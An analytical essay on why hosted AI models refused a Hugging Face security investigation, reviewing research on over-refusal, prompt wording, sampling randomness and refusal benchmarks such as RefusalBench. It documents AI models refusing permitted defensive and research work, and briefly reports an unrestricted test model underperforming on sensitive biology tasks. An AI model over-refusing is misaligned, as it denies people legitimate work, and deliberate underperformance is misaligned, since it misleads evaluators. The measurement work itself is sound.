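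In its disclosure, Hugging Face identifies the model as "zai-org/GLM-5.2", the name of Z.ai's own release, which suggests that it ran the original rather than NVIDIA's compressed build. It does not give the settings or the serving software. If another team runs a compressed copy to fit smaller machines and gets a muddled timeline, that result would not contradict Hugging Face's.

### Measuring knowledge and compliance separately

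The cleanest way to separate what a model can do from what it will do is to test each on its own. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI did this with four models, testing them on dangerous chemistry.

To estimate what the models knew, they used about 400 multiple-choice questions related to what a weapon-maker would need to know, but mild enough that the models almost never refused to answer. To measure compliance, they had a language model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe, and used an automated grader to judge whether each model helped.

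OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge scores, with 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice answers correct, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1, but had lower knowledge scores of 55% and 45%. Among these four models, neither the knowledge score nor the compliance rate was enough to predict the other.

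These scores are out of date, since developers have replaced all four models several times. They were also imprecise. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 50% has a 95% interval of about 35% to 65%, and a model that complied with five requests could have a true rate from 6% to 27%. The gap between GPT-4o and the rest is large enough to be reliable despite this, but any ranking of the other three by compliance would not be. The method is still useful. In a further test on Meta's Llama 3 models, Bowen and colleagues found that versions tuned to be purely helpful kept their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions while refusing much less, which is direct evidence that accuracy and refusal can change independently.

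However, turning safeguards off does not always reveal a model's full ability. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta had tested models "without guardrails" that continued to refuse. Anthropic built a version of Mythos 5 without such safeguards for testing, and found that it considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks. A low score from an unrestricted version may therefore still partly reflect unwillingness.

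The same separation would work on Hugging Face's log. The share of requests that each model accepted would measure willingness. To measure accuracy, the company could take only the passages that all the models accepted and check each model's answers against what the investigators eventually established. Those passages would probably contain less attack code and might be easier, so a tie on them would not prove that the models are equally good at the hard parts. The comparison would still be the first published evidence about accuracy from this case. A low compliance rate was a good result in the FAR.AI study, but the same refusals in response to a defender would be over-refusals.

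### The July case as an experiment

When Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, it changed the model, the host and the filter together. Suppose, for illustration, that the hosted models completed 40% of the work and GLM-5.2 completed all of it. The three changes together would account for the 60-point difference, but we couldn't tell from this case how much each contributed. The entire difference could be due to the filter or to the model.

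Three choices with two options each make eight combinations. The July case covers two of them, which differ on all three choices. The table lists those two, the most informative of the others, and two further comparisons relevant to the claims about nationality and hosting.

| Model | Where it runs | Provider's filter | Result in July | What the result would help to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
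| Opus or Fable | Anthropic's service | Standard | **Observed:** refused much of the work | |
| GLM-5.2 | Hugging Face's machines | None | **Observed:** usable analysis within hours | |
| Opus or Fable | Anthropic's service | Reduced for a verified defender | Missing | Whether approval would have been enough, and which model reads the log better |
| GLM-5.2 | Hugging Face's machines | As strict as Anthropic's | Missing | Whether such a filter would have stopped GLM-5.2 too |
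| Opus or Fable | Hugging Face's machines | None | Missing; customers can't run it | Whether the host matters apart from the filter |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai's service | Z.ai's standard | Missing | Whether Z.ai blocks such work less than Anthropic does |
| GLM-5.2 | An American company's service | That company's standard | Missing | Whether refusals depend on the host or the model |
| American open-weight model | Hugging Face's machines | None | Missing | Whether the developer's nationality matters once the filter is gone |

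The most useful missing result is how Claude would have performed for a verified defender. If it had completed 95% of the work with a reduced filter, *f* would be 55 points in the illustration, leaving 5 for the model and host combined. That would undermine the claim that GLM-5.2 was the better model. It would also weaken David Sacks's argument for looser safeguards in general, because the problem would have been how quickly a defender could get approval. If Claude had still refused most of the work, Sacks would have a stronger case, since even a customer Anthropic had vetted could not have used the product.

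His comparison of American and Chinese models requires the rows for Z.ai's service and the American open-weight model. If Z.ai's own service had also blocked the log, the July result would be about self-hosting and have little to do with China. A single result in each row would answer the question only for those companies and that log. The filter probably accounts for most of the gap, since Hugging Face complained about blocks and the benchmark RefusalBench found that refusals varied with the provider.

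The equation adds the three effects together, but they may interact. For example, Fable's filter reads the model's internal activity, so a similar filter built for GLM-5.2 could flag different passages. Measuring such interactions requires testing all eight combinations of model, safeguards and route. Outsiders can't test the two that run Claude on a customer's own machines, because Anthropic does not release the weights, so they can narrow the question considerably but not settle it.

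### When the whole package is what matters

A buyer may reply that these distinctions don't matter, because nobody buys the weights alone. If the product won't read the log, the buyer has the same problem whether the cause is the training, the filter or the account type.

That was right for Hugging Face in the middle of its investigation. It had to choose between the services it could use that day, and the failed requests directly tested one of them. The same holds for any team using the same access route, the same kind of account and similar material at about the same time. Such a team would waste effort by separating *m* from *f*.

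A company that already has Defense Access is buying a different package from the one that failed in July. A company that lacks the hardware for GLM-5.2 and would have to rent it from a host is also buying a different package. Anthropic has since changed its models, filters and approval rules, while a copy of GLM-5.2 on a company's own disks will behave the same way next year unless someone changes the set-up. Forrester, a firm that advises technology buyers, had warned that organisations increasingly depend on safety controls and service restrictions "that someone else operates". Buyers therefore have a reason to retest the hosted package from time to time.

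The reply doesn't help someone arguing about policy. If a government relaxes its demands on safeguards, the filters change and perhaps the training does too, but the weights' underlying ability and the customer's choice of host stay much the same. Predicting how that would affect defenders requires an estimate of *f*, and the July case provides only the sum.

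## How wording and chance change the outcome

The same model, with the same account and filter, can answer a request in the morning and refuse it in the afternoon. A language model's replies are partly random, and the odds of a refusal change with the wording of the request and what the person has already said in the conversation. Someone who reports a refusal has often seen only one of several replies the model could have given.

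### Why the same request can get two answers

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the reply to a borderline request has a 70% chance of opening with "Here" and a 30% chance of opening with "Sorry". The first word largely determines whether the model goes on to help or refuse, so about three in ten people who send this request will get a refusal.

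A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely token. At a temperature of *T*, the software raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/*T*. At a temperature of 1, the odds of "Here" over "Sorry" are 7 to 3. At 0.5 they are 49 to 9, which cuts refusals from 30% to about 16%. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of drawing the more likely token approaches 100%. Users of commercial apps usually can't see this setting.

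In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often refusals change from run to run. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, with five runs at each of four temperatures, and had another model label each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. At temperature 1, the label changed at least once in five runs for 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where there should be no randomness, it still changed for 5% to 12%. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change which word a model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the labelling model was inconsistent in some cases.

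These figures come from requests that a model ought to refuse, so they don't show how consistently a large hosted model answers a defender's request. But the instability was greatest where it was unclear whether the request was harmful. In a closer look at one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same label. By that standard, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of those about self-harm. A defender's request that contains attack code is also a borderline case, so chance may affect the reply more than the overall rates suggest.

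Earlier context can affect a reply because the model processes the whole conversation each time it responds. If one investigator asks about a suspicious command in a new conversation, and another asks the same question after pasting in forty pages of malicious code, the model receives different inputs. It also receives different inputs when two customers' software adds different standing instructions, known as a system prompt. The benchmark RefusalBench directly tests the influence of system prompts.

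### Runs, phrasings and tasks

The outcome can therefore vary in three ways, and each needs a different check.

| Source of variation | What stays the same | What changes | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | The model, its settings and the exact input | The random draws | Send the identical input again in a new conversation |
| Phrasings | The job | The wording, the format and the earlier context | Ask for the same thing in other words |
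| Tasks | The kind of work | The particular log, program or question | Try other jobs of the same kind |

A typical anecdote describes one attempt at one task with one wording. If the model refused, it may have done so by chance, because of the wording, or because it almost always refuses that task. In the first case the user could have tried again, and in the last they needed another model. The anecdote alone doesn't show which case it was. A success is just as ambiguous, and a weaker model can easily do better in a single trial.

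The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Count a refusal as 1 and an answer as 0, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be the amounts of variance that come from tasks, phrasings and runs. If a tester tries *T* tasks, with *W* phrasings of each and *R* runs of each phrasing, the variance of the measured refusal rate is

*a*/*T* + *b*/(*TW*) + *c*/(*TWR*).

In an anecdote, *T*, *W* and *R* are all 1, so all three sources of variance count in full. Suppose a model refuses half of all requests of some kind, which makes the total variance 0.25, with tasks contributing 0.12, phrasings 0.05 and runs 0.08. A single request then has a standard error of 50 percentage points as an estimate of the refusal rate. Sending the same request 30 times is a good way to learn how often the model refuses that request, but it only reduces the standard error for the whole kind of request to 42 points, because the task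 and the phrasing never change. Sending 30 different tasks once each reduces it to 9 points.

Unlike a typical anecdote, the Hugging Face case probably involved hundreds of requests, so the blocks are very unlikely to have been a single chance result. We can be fairly confident that Opus and Fable would have refused much of that log again the next day. But the requests came from one team and concerned one attack, so we know much less about how the models would have treated another team's log, or the same log with different instructions.

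### Refusals at a cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how wording affects defenders. The researchers, who work at the AI data company Scale AI, studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. They treated every prompt as legitimate because the competition had authorised the work.

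The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The refusal rate was 30.5% for prompts containing one of eleven security terms, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% for the rest. It was also higher when students said they had permission, for example by mentioning that they were on the "blue team" (the defenders), at 21.8% compared with 11.6% for prompts without such a claim. When the researchers reran those prompts without the claims, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

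Refusal rates also varied widely with the type of work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak points in a computer's set-up), 34.3% about malware analysis, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis. Hugging Face's job was nominally log analysis, but its log was full of attack commands and malicious code, so the rate for malware analysis is probably the better guide.

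The models' refusals depended on more than the presence of particular words. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the presence of security terms or a claim of permission scored 0.57, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. Replacing a single alarming word may therefore do little if the request still resembles an attacker's.

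All three models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them and added new filters, so the rates are out of date. The way the study counted refusals is a more serious problem. Software searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't help", "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful explanation of malware might well contain either of the last two and be miscounted as a refusal.

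Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The software agreed with them on 80%, but it counted 50% as refusals and they counted 35%, so it wrongly flagged 35 replies and missed 5 real refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper limits, but this doesn't quite follow. The software flagged half of the checked sample and only about an eighth of the full dataset, so the sample evidently contained extra flagged replies. If the software also missed 5% of the unflagged replies in the full dataset, the missed refusals would roughly offset the wrongly flagged replies, and the true overall rate would still be about 12%.

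The comparison between prompts with and without security terms is harder to defend. False alarms are probably most common in replies about malware and exploits, so they would inflate the refusal count in the group where the study found the most refusals. The comparison is also observational. Different students wrote the two groups of prompts about different jobs, although the paper describes the groups as semantically equivalent. A prompt that mentions a payload is probably a more sensitive request than one about a firewall rule.

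Some of the groups were also small. The highest rate in the study, 50%, was for prompts with both a security term and a claim of permission. There were only about ten such prompts, based on a calculation from the published percentages.

Removing the claims of permission was a real experiment, because the task stayed the same while the wording changed. The new refusal rate of 13.7% is close to the 11.6% for prompts that never contained a claim, which suggests that the claims caused most of the gap. But judging by the percentages, only about 130 prompts contained a claim, so the rate fell by about ten refusals. The paper describes rewriting the prompts that the models had refused. If only those prompts were resent, the rate could not rise, and some of the ten might have succeeded on a second try without any change. Resending the refused prompts unchanged would have shown how many, but the paper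 reports no such control.

Its published example has the same weakness. A student asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, for "a cybersecurity competition try-out". Llama refused. When the prompt said "challenge" instead and no longer mentioned training "cyber athletes", Llama helped. The answer may have changed because of the new wording or by chance. The example also shows that "defensive" is a loose label for these prompts, since the program is an attacker's tool even if students use it for practice.

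The study still gives good reason to think that models refuse security work too often and that wording affects how often they refuse. It also weakens the criticism that the Hugging Face team might have got its answers by explaining who it was, since that might have made refusals more likely, at least with the models of 2024.

### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

Researchers disagree about how much wording affects whether models get answers right. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, found that changing one character in the prompt could change a model's score greatly. Many standard tests show the model a few worked examples before the real question, and the researchers varied only the character that separated those examples. They tried 30 characters, including commas, hash signs and question marks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of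 academic subjects, scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. By choosing the character, the researchers could put any of the three models in first place.

GPT-4o's score ranged even more widely, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". But its average over all the characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark was an extreme outlier. The gap between the best and worst of the 30 characters is a poor guide to the score someone would get with an ordinary one.

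Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from crude scoring. Scoring software often expects an answer in a fixed format, or looks only at the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates and scored the answers both with such software and with a language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's score from the software ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between the rankings from different templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means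 an identical order.

This does not fully explain away the earlier result, because the 12 templates varied the instructions and the answer format, not the character separating the worked examples. Su and colleagues also looked inside the models during a dictionary look-up task and found that good separators directed more of the model's attention to the words it needed, which suggests that part of the effect is real. But anyone who sees a 20-point swing from formatting should first check whether the model's answers changed or only how they were scored.

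In *Flaw or Artifact?*, people marked the model's answers to a sample of questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the result. The paper's conclusion plays down this share, but it is the paper's most useful figure for judging anecdotes. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest science test in the study, it was 48%. The average score hardly changes between templates because gains on some questions offset losses on others. An anecdote usually involves only one question, so there are no other results to offset a loss.

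Automated judges have a similar weakness. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models grade answers using five versions of the instructions that people considered equivalent. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. When the same judge graded the same answers repeatedly with identical instructions and almost no randomness, agreement was 0.89. It fell to 0.39 when the temperature, which controls randomness, was 0.7. Across the reworded instructions, agreement was 0.24 by the paper's headline figure, although its breakdown by type of judgement averages 0.40. For human graders given the same rewordings, agreement was 0.80.

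Rewording the instructions sometimes changed which model came first. When judges graded the correctness of answers to factual questions, the ranking changed in 43% of the comparisons between two versions of the instructions, but in one test of everyday dialogue it never changed. Each ranking covered four models and 100 answers, so some of the swaps may have been between nearly equal models.

These results only partly undermine Hua and colleagues' defence of language models. Their judge only had to decide whether an answer matched a known correct one, and human markers largely agreed with it. Most of the unstable judges had to give marks on a scale of five or ten. A team that asks a model which of two attack timelines is better has no answer key at the time, so the model's judgement is less reliable.

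Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, compared 20 prompts on samples of mathematics and general knowledge questions. They drew five samples of each size and removed the randomness from the replies. Even with 200 questions in a sample, the prompt that won most often came first in only one to three of the five draws. The study covered three small models, and bad prompts did badly fairly consistently. But if 200 questions often can't identify the best of 20 prompts, someone who blames a failure on the user's wording can't show that a new wording is better with one success.

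These four studies suggest that sensible changes of wording usually have a small effect on a model's average score, as long as the scoring is sound. But such changes can have a large effect on the result for a single question, and on the ranking of models or prompts with similar scores. None of the studies measured refusals, and the competition data and the repeated runs are better evidence about those.

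### Right once and right every time

A model can also do very well on average and still fail often enough to produce many anecdotes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with a starting question and three variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the variants change the wording, objects or layout, so they mix differences in phrasing with differences in task.

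The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) also describes a stricter measure, under which a model passes a family only if it solves all four variants across repeated attempts. On that measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%.

Even 85.8% is higher than we would expect if errors were random. Two attempts at each of four variants make eight answers, and a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each one right would get all eight right only 78% of the time. More attempts would lower that figure. The errors must therefore cluster, with the model almost always right on most families and often wrong on a few. Someone who sees a strong model fail an easy question has probably found one of its weak spots, where it is much more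 likely to fail again than we would expect from a 3% error rate.

Success stories are even less informative. Kelly and colleagues also report a lenient measure, which gives a model credit if it succeeds in any of four tries. The 12 models they chart scored between 98.5% and 100% on this measure, but between 18.6% and 92.4% on the strict one. People could truthfully report that any of these models had solved nearly any of these problems, and readers could not tell from those reports which models were reliable.

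The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results may be weak evidence of how well models read a text log.

Small error rates still matter in long jobs. If a hosted model refuses 1% of a team's requests at random, "It refused during our investigation" will be true of about 95% of investigations that take 300 requests. With a refusal rate of 0.1%, it would still be true of about a quarter of them. Hugging Face's report that the models refused a large part of the work is therefore far more informative than a report of one refusal would have been.

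### How many tries a fair retelling needs

One try is enough to support the claim "It refused my request on Tuesday," but "It refuses this request" needs repeated runs of the identical text, each in a new conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that one run agreed with the verdict from many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but only 90.3% at a temperature of 1, where three runs raised the figure to about 95%. He recommends ten runs when the results cover several temperatures. Ten is also sensible for someone who can't see the temperature setting. If a model refuses all ten times, we can be 95% confident that its refusal rate for that exact text is above 74%, by the same calculation used earlier for tries without a refusal.

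Testing the claim "It refuses this job, however you ask" also requires several phrasings. There is no agreed number, but the study of automated judges used five and Hua and colleagues used twelve. Five phrasings with three runs each would be a reasonable minimum, or 15 requests for one model and 30 for a comparison of two. Both models should get the same phrasings, and the tester should write them all before seeing any results. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to keep rewording the request for the favourite until it succeeds and to give up on the other model after one try.

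If a model refuses all 15 requests, the job itself is very likely the problem. If it refuses every run of one phrasing and answers the rest, that phrasing is probably the cause. If refusals are scattered across all five phrasings, chance plays a large part, and anyone telling the story should report how many requests were refused. Finding out how the model treats other jobs of the same kind would require testing more tasks.

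A team in the middle of an incident has no time for this test, and resending blocked material could get its account flagged, a risk that Clement Delangue mentioned in July. The team can save the requests and run the test afterwards, with the provider's agreement if necessary. Even if it never does, it can publish the wording it used and how many times it tried. Readers would learn more from that than from most of these stories.

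## Measuring how often models refuse

Stories about refusals leave out the comparable requests that got an answer. A refusal test counts both refusals and answers by sending every model the same requests, chosen in advance, and recording each reply. The most detailed recent test concerns biology rather than security. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models the same questions about protein design. The results are still relevant to the Hugging Face case because the models included four versions of Claude, an earlier version of GLM, and models from four other Chinese companies.

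### Building a refusal test

Suppose a security organisation wants to know how often hosted models refuse to help investigate break-ins. It first needs a set of requests, for example passages from 250 attack logs, each with a question an investigator would ask. If the true refusal rate is 20% and the requests are independent, 250 of them are enough to estimate it to within about five percentage points. The organisation should settle the list before any model sees it and choose requests that resemble the work it cares about. In RefusalBench, Claude models refused 10% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of harmless requests to design an enzyme, so a different mix of tasks would have produced a very different average.

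A test containing only legitimate requests would give a perfect score to a model that answers everyone, including attackers. Each legitimate request therefore needs a harmful counterpart that matches it in length, format and vocabulary, so that the model can tell the two apart only by what they ask for. Attack logs make this fairly easy, since both requests can use the same passage. The legitimate request could ask which stolen credentials the company should cancel, while the harmful one could ask how to change the intruder's code so that the company would miss it next time.

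The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and the *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful requests that it refuses. *Youden's J* is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It comes from medicine, where it measures how well a test separates sick patients from healthy ones. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones has a J of 0.7. Perfect separation gives 1, while refusing everything and answering everything both give 0. Models with the same J can make different kinds of error, and users care about the difference. A model that refuses all harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones also has a J of 0.7, as does one that refuses 70% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, but a defender would much prefer the second.

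The tester should send each request several times, because a single run can badly understate how often a persistent user will get a model to comply. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, describes a preview of a safety test for AI agents that Arena published in December 2026. Arena took 735 harmful requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no internet connection. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied at least once in five tries for 28.8% of requests. For the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the figures were 44.2% and 68.3%. If every request had had the same independent chance of success on each run, the second figure would have been about 95%. The model evidently refused some requests almost every time, so the tester needs many different requests as well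 as repeated runs.

The tester also has to record the date, the model version and how they accessed the model, and to note for each refusal whether the provider's software blocked the request or the model itself replied.

Deciding which replies count as refusals is difficult. In 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the model refused only after using a tool to act on the request. A grader who read only the final message would miss the tool use. In a follow-up test, RefusalBench used a new panel of three language models as judges. One judge labelled 58% of the replies it was given as non-responsive, although many contained long technical answers. With no system prompt, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had a refusal rate of 15%, but the rate would have been 93% if non-responsive replies had been counted as refusals.

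People should therefore check a random sample of all the graded replies. In RefusalBench's main test, an expert reviewed about 26 of more than 12,000 replies, a tenth of the 257 on which the three judges all gave different labels. That review could show how to settle disagreements, but it could not reveal replies that all three judges misread in the same way.

Finally, each rate needs an interval that reflects the number of separate prompts. RefusalBench reports a false-positive rate of 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 27.6% to 39.6%. That interval is calculated as if all 235 runs were separate observations, but they come from only 47 prompts, each run five times. Claude's replies also varied little from run to run. Even Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gave different results in only 6 of 703 matched runs. If all five runs of a prompt always agree, there are only 47 separate observations,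 and the interval widens to about 22% to 48%.

### Earlier tests

XSTest was the first test designed specifically for over-refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts that resemble them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well.

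OR-Bench used the same idea on a much larger scale, with 80,000 prompts. According to Weidener and colleagues' summary, the safer of the 32 models it tested also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page covers a small public part of it, with 150 harmless and 150 toxic prompts and 26 models that are now old. Because the two sets are equal in size, J is twice the share of correct responses minus one. The best model, a version of GPT-4, responded correctly 92% of the time, for a J of 0.84. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B scored 50%, for a J of zero, which a model would also get by refusing everything. A phrase-matching program graded the responses, so some of these scores may be slightly off.

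### What RefusalBench did

Within one week, Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence had sent the same routine prompts to different providers and received useful answers from one and flat refusals from another. They wanted to know whether this anecdote reflected a real difference, how large the difference was, and whether it depended on the provider's country.

They wrote 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in a group ask for the same job, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, but the target changes:

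- The *benign* version uses an ordinary human protein.
- The *borderline* version uses a protein from a dangerous germ, such as the tuberculosis bacterium.
- The *dual-use* version uses a toxin, or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls.

Every model received each prompt five times, with a short system prompt telling it to be a helpful research assistant. Three language models sorted the replies into full answers, partial answers, indirect refusals, direct refusals and non-responsive replies. None of them judged replies from its own company's models. An indirect refusal is one that deflects the question or answers a narrower one. A model from NVIDIA was added to the test later and had a separate pair of judges.

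A low refusal rate on these prompts could mean that a model has good judgement or that it has no working safeguards. To tell which, Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 further prompts that explicitly ask for something harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. Seven models refused these in all 75 runs. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused in only one run each, so their low refusal rates on the earlier prompts are not evidence of good judgement.

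In the abstract, refusal rates on the main prompts range from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, counting both direct and indirect refusals. A passage in the results gives the range as 0.6% to 94.9% under the same label, but those numbers fit a count that also includes non-responsive replies. The definition makes little difference for most models but a large one for DeepSeek R1, whose refusal rate on benign prompts is 0.4% in the main results and 11.9% in the supplement, probably because the supplement also counts non-responsive replies.

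The table shows eight of the 19 models. Its benign and dual-use columns count direct and indirect refusals together. Both versions of J take the false-positive rate from the benign prompts, but they take the true-positive rate from different sets.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Harmful check prompts refused | J with dual-use prompts | J with check prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
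| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

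### Country and provider

Kimi K2.6 refused more than every American model, which would be unexpected if Chinese models generally refused less, as David Sacks's comparison suggests. Weidener and colleagues compared the benign refusal rates of ten American models with those of six Asian ones, all from Chinese companies, and found no detectable difference (p = 0.393). Their published table gives slightly more support to Sacks. If each American model is paired with each Asian one, the American model refused more often in 38 of the 60 pairs, counting ties as half, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2. That is weak evidence, and the test is too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

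The results for GLM and Claude broadly match the Hugging Face story. GLM-5, from the same series as GLM-5.2, refused 0.4% of benign prompts, while the four Claude models refused between 32.3% and 76.6%. GLM-5 ran behind a public API in this test, so self-hosting can't explain its low rate. These results support the conclusion that Claude refuses more legitimate work than GLM in protein design, but the test offers little support for the same conclusion about American and Chinese models in general.

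A measured refusal rate may not apply to another field or a later version of the model. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly all the protein-design prompts in May, but in July Andrew Ng's team used its successor, Kimi K3, to complete a security review that American coding agents had not finished. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused about a third of benign prompts, while Opus 4.7 refused more than three-quarters. All three refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7's stricter behaviour brought no measured benefit on those prompts, and J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. RefusalBench has no figure for Claude Fable 5 because it came out after the test.

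The clearest difference was between Anthropic and the other providers. After adjusting for task type and risk level, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models. If a comparable model from another provider refused 10% of the time, its odds of refusing would be 1 to 9. Multiplying by 21 gives odds of 21 to 9, or a refusal rate of 70%. The 95% interval for the multiplier is 14.6 to 30.3 if prompts are the unit of analysis and 5.7 to 77.6 if models are. The wider interval is the right one here because the question is how one provider's models differ from other providers' models. In the same example, it corresponds to refusal rates from 39% to 90%.

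Three of the four Claude models gave almost identical results, so the results may be evidence about one filter more than about four models. Weidener and colleagues attribute the effect to Anthropic's access path, not to the models' weights. They note that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason, a safety policy, but much of that uniformity comes from their procedure, which automatically assigned that reason to any reply a provider's filter had blocked. Better evidence is that all of Claude's refusals on the 15 harmful prompts came back as content-filter responses instead of text from the model.

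The follow-up test of system prompts also points to a filter. It used 36 of the prompts, five of the models and four alternatives to the original system prompt. The first was no system prompt. The second described the model as a senior researcher with good judgement about risk, the third described the user as a qualified researcher doing approved work, and the fourth told the model to refuse whenever it was in doubt.

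With the cautious instruction, Amazon's Nova Pro went from refusing no prompts to refusing 86.7% of them, and Mistral Large 3 went from 0% to 35.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed between 94.4% and 100% throughout, and Sonnet 4.6 between 80.6% and 87.2%. Opus's refusal rate had little room to rise, so its stability under the cautious prompt means little. Removing the system prompt or vouching for the user did not lower the rate much, which is more informative.

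Telling Sonnet that the user was a qualified researcher may even have made it refuse more often. It refused 41.7% of the benign prompts under the original instructions and 61.7% when told this. Campbell and colleagues found a similar effect when students said they had permission. Weidener and colleagues call the change in Sonnet's refusal rate real, but it is based on 12 prompts, and the two intervals overlap.

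### Which refusals were correct

RefusalBench's main version of J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, and this is its biggest weakness. RefusalBench says that these prompts retain "legitimate research context". One of them asks for a protein that binds tightly to a toxin made by *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Someone might want such a protein to detect or neutralise the toxin. A provider may still have good reasons to refuse, but treating the refusal as if it had stopped an attacker assumes that refusing was correct, which is the question in dispute.

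OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in August 2025, describes dual-use prompts as ones with unclear intent. Its example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework, which could come from someone preparing a display, doing a school project or building explosives. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within its safety limits, instead of choosing between full help and refusal. A count of refusals also leaves out answers that fall between those two. In RefusalBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of dual-use prompts but gave partial answers to another 64%.

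Weidener and colleagues publish the alternative J, based on the 15 explicitly harmful prompts, and it changes the ranking considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview moves from eighth to second, and GLM-5 from ninth to fourth, just ahead of all four Claude models. GLM-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.73 to 0.68, is well within the error of a 15-prompt test, but under the main version Claude Sonnet 4.6 led by 0.68 to 0.09. The alternative is also flawed, because the 15 harmful prompts differ in form from the benign ones and may be easier to recognise.

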